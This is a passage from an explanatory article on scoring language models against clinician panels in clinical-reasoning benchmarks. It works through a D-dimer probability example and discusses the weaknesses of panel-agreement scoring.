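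Exam questions may encourage this habit. In a MedQA vignette, nearly every detail is there for a reason, so a model that treats each one as significant will usually do well. On the ward, many findings change very little, and clinicians learn to answer "no difference". Writing several sentences about a new finding may also lead a model to overestimate its importance. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

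### Agreement with a panel

The lower scores may also be partly the fault of the scoring, which rewards agreement with clinicians whether or not they are right. The D-dimer question shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the woman's chance of an embolism is 60% before the test, and that the result is normal in 5% of patients who have an embolism and 40% of those who don't. After a normal result, her chance is

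(0.60 × 0.05)/(0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.40) ≈ 16%

A fall from 60% to 16% surely counts as "much less likely", so −2 is a good answer. But it earns only 0.4 marks from the invented panel, so a model that worked out the probability correctly would look overconfident. The ten clinicians who chose −1 were perhaps thinking about treatment. A 16% chance of a deadly clot is still far too high to send her home, so the normal result wouldn't change what they did next.

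The rating scale makes this worse because it doesn't define how large a change counts as "much", so two people can agree on both probabilities and still choose different ratings. Panels' ratings often cluster near the middle, so a model that avoids the ends of the scale may gain marks without reasoning any better. A tester should therefore calculate what a program that always answered 0 would score.

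Marks depend more on chance when the panel is small. Traditional scoring calls for a large panel, but *ER-Reason* used three emergency physicians because of the expertise and work required. Under the usual rule, if three clinicians choose three different ratings, each rating earns full marks. If one of them then switches to a colleague's rating, the rating they dropped earns nothing.

Supporters of the method can reply that medicine often has no better standard. Nobody knows exactly how much a vague family history changes the chance of a rare disease, and scoring against a panel at least reflects the experts' disagreement, which a single answer key would leave out. A model whose judgements differ sharply from those of experienced doctors may also order needless tests, even if its arithmetic is correct.

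That reply works best for questions where no good data exist. Where studies have measured how well a test performs, as they have for the D-dimer, a tester could ask the model for the probability of disease before and after the result and compare both answers with calculated values. The tester would then need the panel only for the remaining questions. A model that disagreed with the panel on those would either be wrong about the evidence or have information the panel lacked.
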